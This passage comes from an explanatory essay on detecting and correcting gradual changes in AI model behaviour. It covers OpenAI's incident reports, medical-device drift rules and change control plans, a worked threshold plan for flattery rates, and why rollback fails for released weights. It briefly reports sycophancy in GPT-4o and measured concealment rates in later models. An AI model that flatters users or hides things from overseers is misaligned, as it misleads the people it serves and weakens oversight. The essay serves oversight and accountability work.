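3. They aim to publish a straightforward case within six business days, and one that needs a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases have no fixed timetable.

The attack on Hugging Face would have counted as a complex case, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The framework therefore sets no deadline for the kind of incident outsiders most need to hear about, though the laws may still require a report to the authorities.

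This framework would cover sycophancy, because OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged it in April 2025. It would also cover the wiki posts. But an employee has to notice the behaviour first, and OpenAI then decides whether to tell the public. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators.

The framework is also built around individual cases. OpenAI warns that its reports don't show how often such behaviour occurs, and frequency is what matters in a gradual change. The rates of concealment in GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are more useful. If OpenAI published a rate like this every month, measured the same way each time, outsiders could run a CUSUM test on it.

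### Fixing the response in advance

None of these rules specifies how large a change in behaviour must be before a company has to act. Medical device regulators have gone further. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) sets out the consensus of an expert group that the UK's medicines regulator convened. In one of its examples, an AI system that reads breast scans recalled three times as many women for further tests after a software update to the scanning equipment, although the AI model had not changed.

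Rotalinti and colleagues recommend judging drift by its speed, size, cause and impact. The cause determines the remedy. After the scanner update, the hospital needed to adjust the score at which the system recalls a patient. If doctors had instead adopted a new definition of the disease, the manufacturer might have had to retrain the model.

A manufacturer can agree some changes with the regulator in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. The plan describes each expected change, how the manufacturer will test it and what effects it could have. Once the regulator has approved the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. Changes outside the plan need a new review.

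A chatbot provider could write a similar plan for sycophancy. Suppose it grades 2,000 conversations a day and normally finds flattery in 4% of them. Chance moves this figure by about 0.4 percentage points, so a reading of 6% would almost never happen by chance alone. The plan could say that at 6% a named engineer starts an investigation the same day, and that at 10% the provider restores the previous version within 24 hours unless a named executive objects in writing. The baseline would stay at 4% across releases so that a series of small rises can't go unnoticed. In April 2025, OpenAI's managers had no such rule to weigh against the good results of the A/B test.

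The comparison with medical devices has limits. A breast-screening system has one purpose, so its manufacturer can define failure, but people use a chatbot for thousands of purposes. A plan of this kind also covers only the changes that somebody thought to name. For other changes, a provider could set a rule based on people's judgements, such as delaying a launch if three expert testers independently say that a model feels wrong.

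### Why rollback works only for hosted models

A provider can restore the previous version only if it controls the copies that people use. The weights of a hosted model stay on the provider's servers, which handle every request. If the provider has kept the old weights, it can direct requests to them, and users get the old model back without doing anything, as they did with GPT-4o in April 2025.

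A rollback also works only if the old version is sound, and the March version of GPT-4o was itself sycophantic. If the fault lies in the software around the model, as it did with Claude Code, the provider has to restore that software instead. A rollback affects only future replies. It can't undo a message that someone sent on a chatbot's advice, or a visa application that an agent filed. It doesn't reverse changes in people's habits either. If the pupils in the first example have stopped working out answers for themselves, restoring last term's tutor won't make them start again.

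When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own computers. The developer can't switch off or replace these copies, which is why a participant in one of the NIST workshops called such models "impossible to retract". The developer can publish a corrected version and a warning, but everyone who runs the old version has to hear about the problem and choose to update. Those who have fine-tuned their copy would have to repeat that work on the corrected version. The developer may not learn of the fault, because it doesn't see users' conversations with these copies.

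Released weights protect people from silent updates. A hospital that runs its own copy of a model knows the weights will stay the same until it changes them, though its patients and its staff's habits may change. It would have less protection if it rented the same model from a hosting company, as the audits by Gao and colleagues showed.

A developer could offer a model on its own servers for several months before publishing the weights. If faults appeared in those months, the developer could still withdraw the model. This would not help with a change that takes a year of use to develop, because people would already have their own copies by then.
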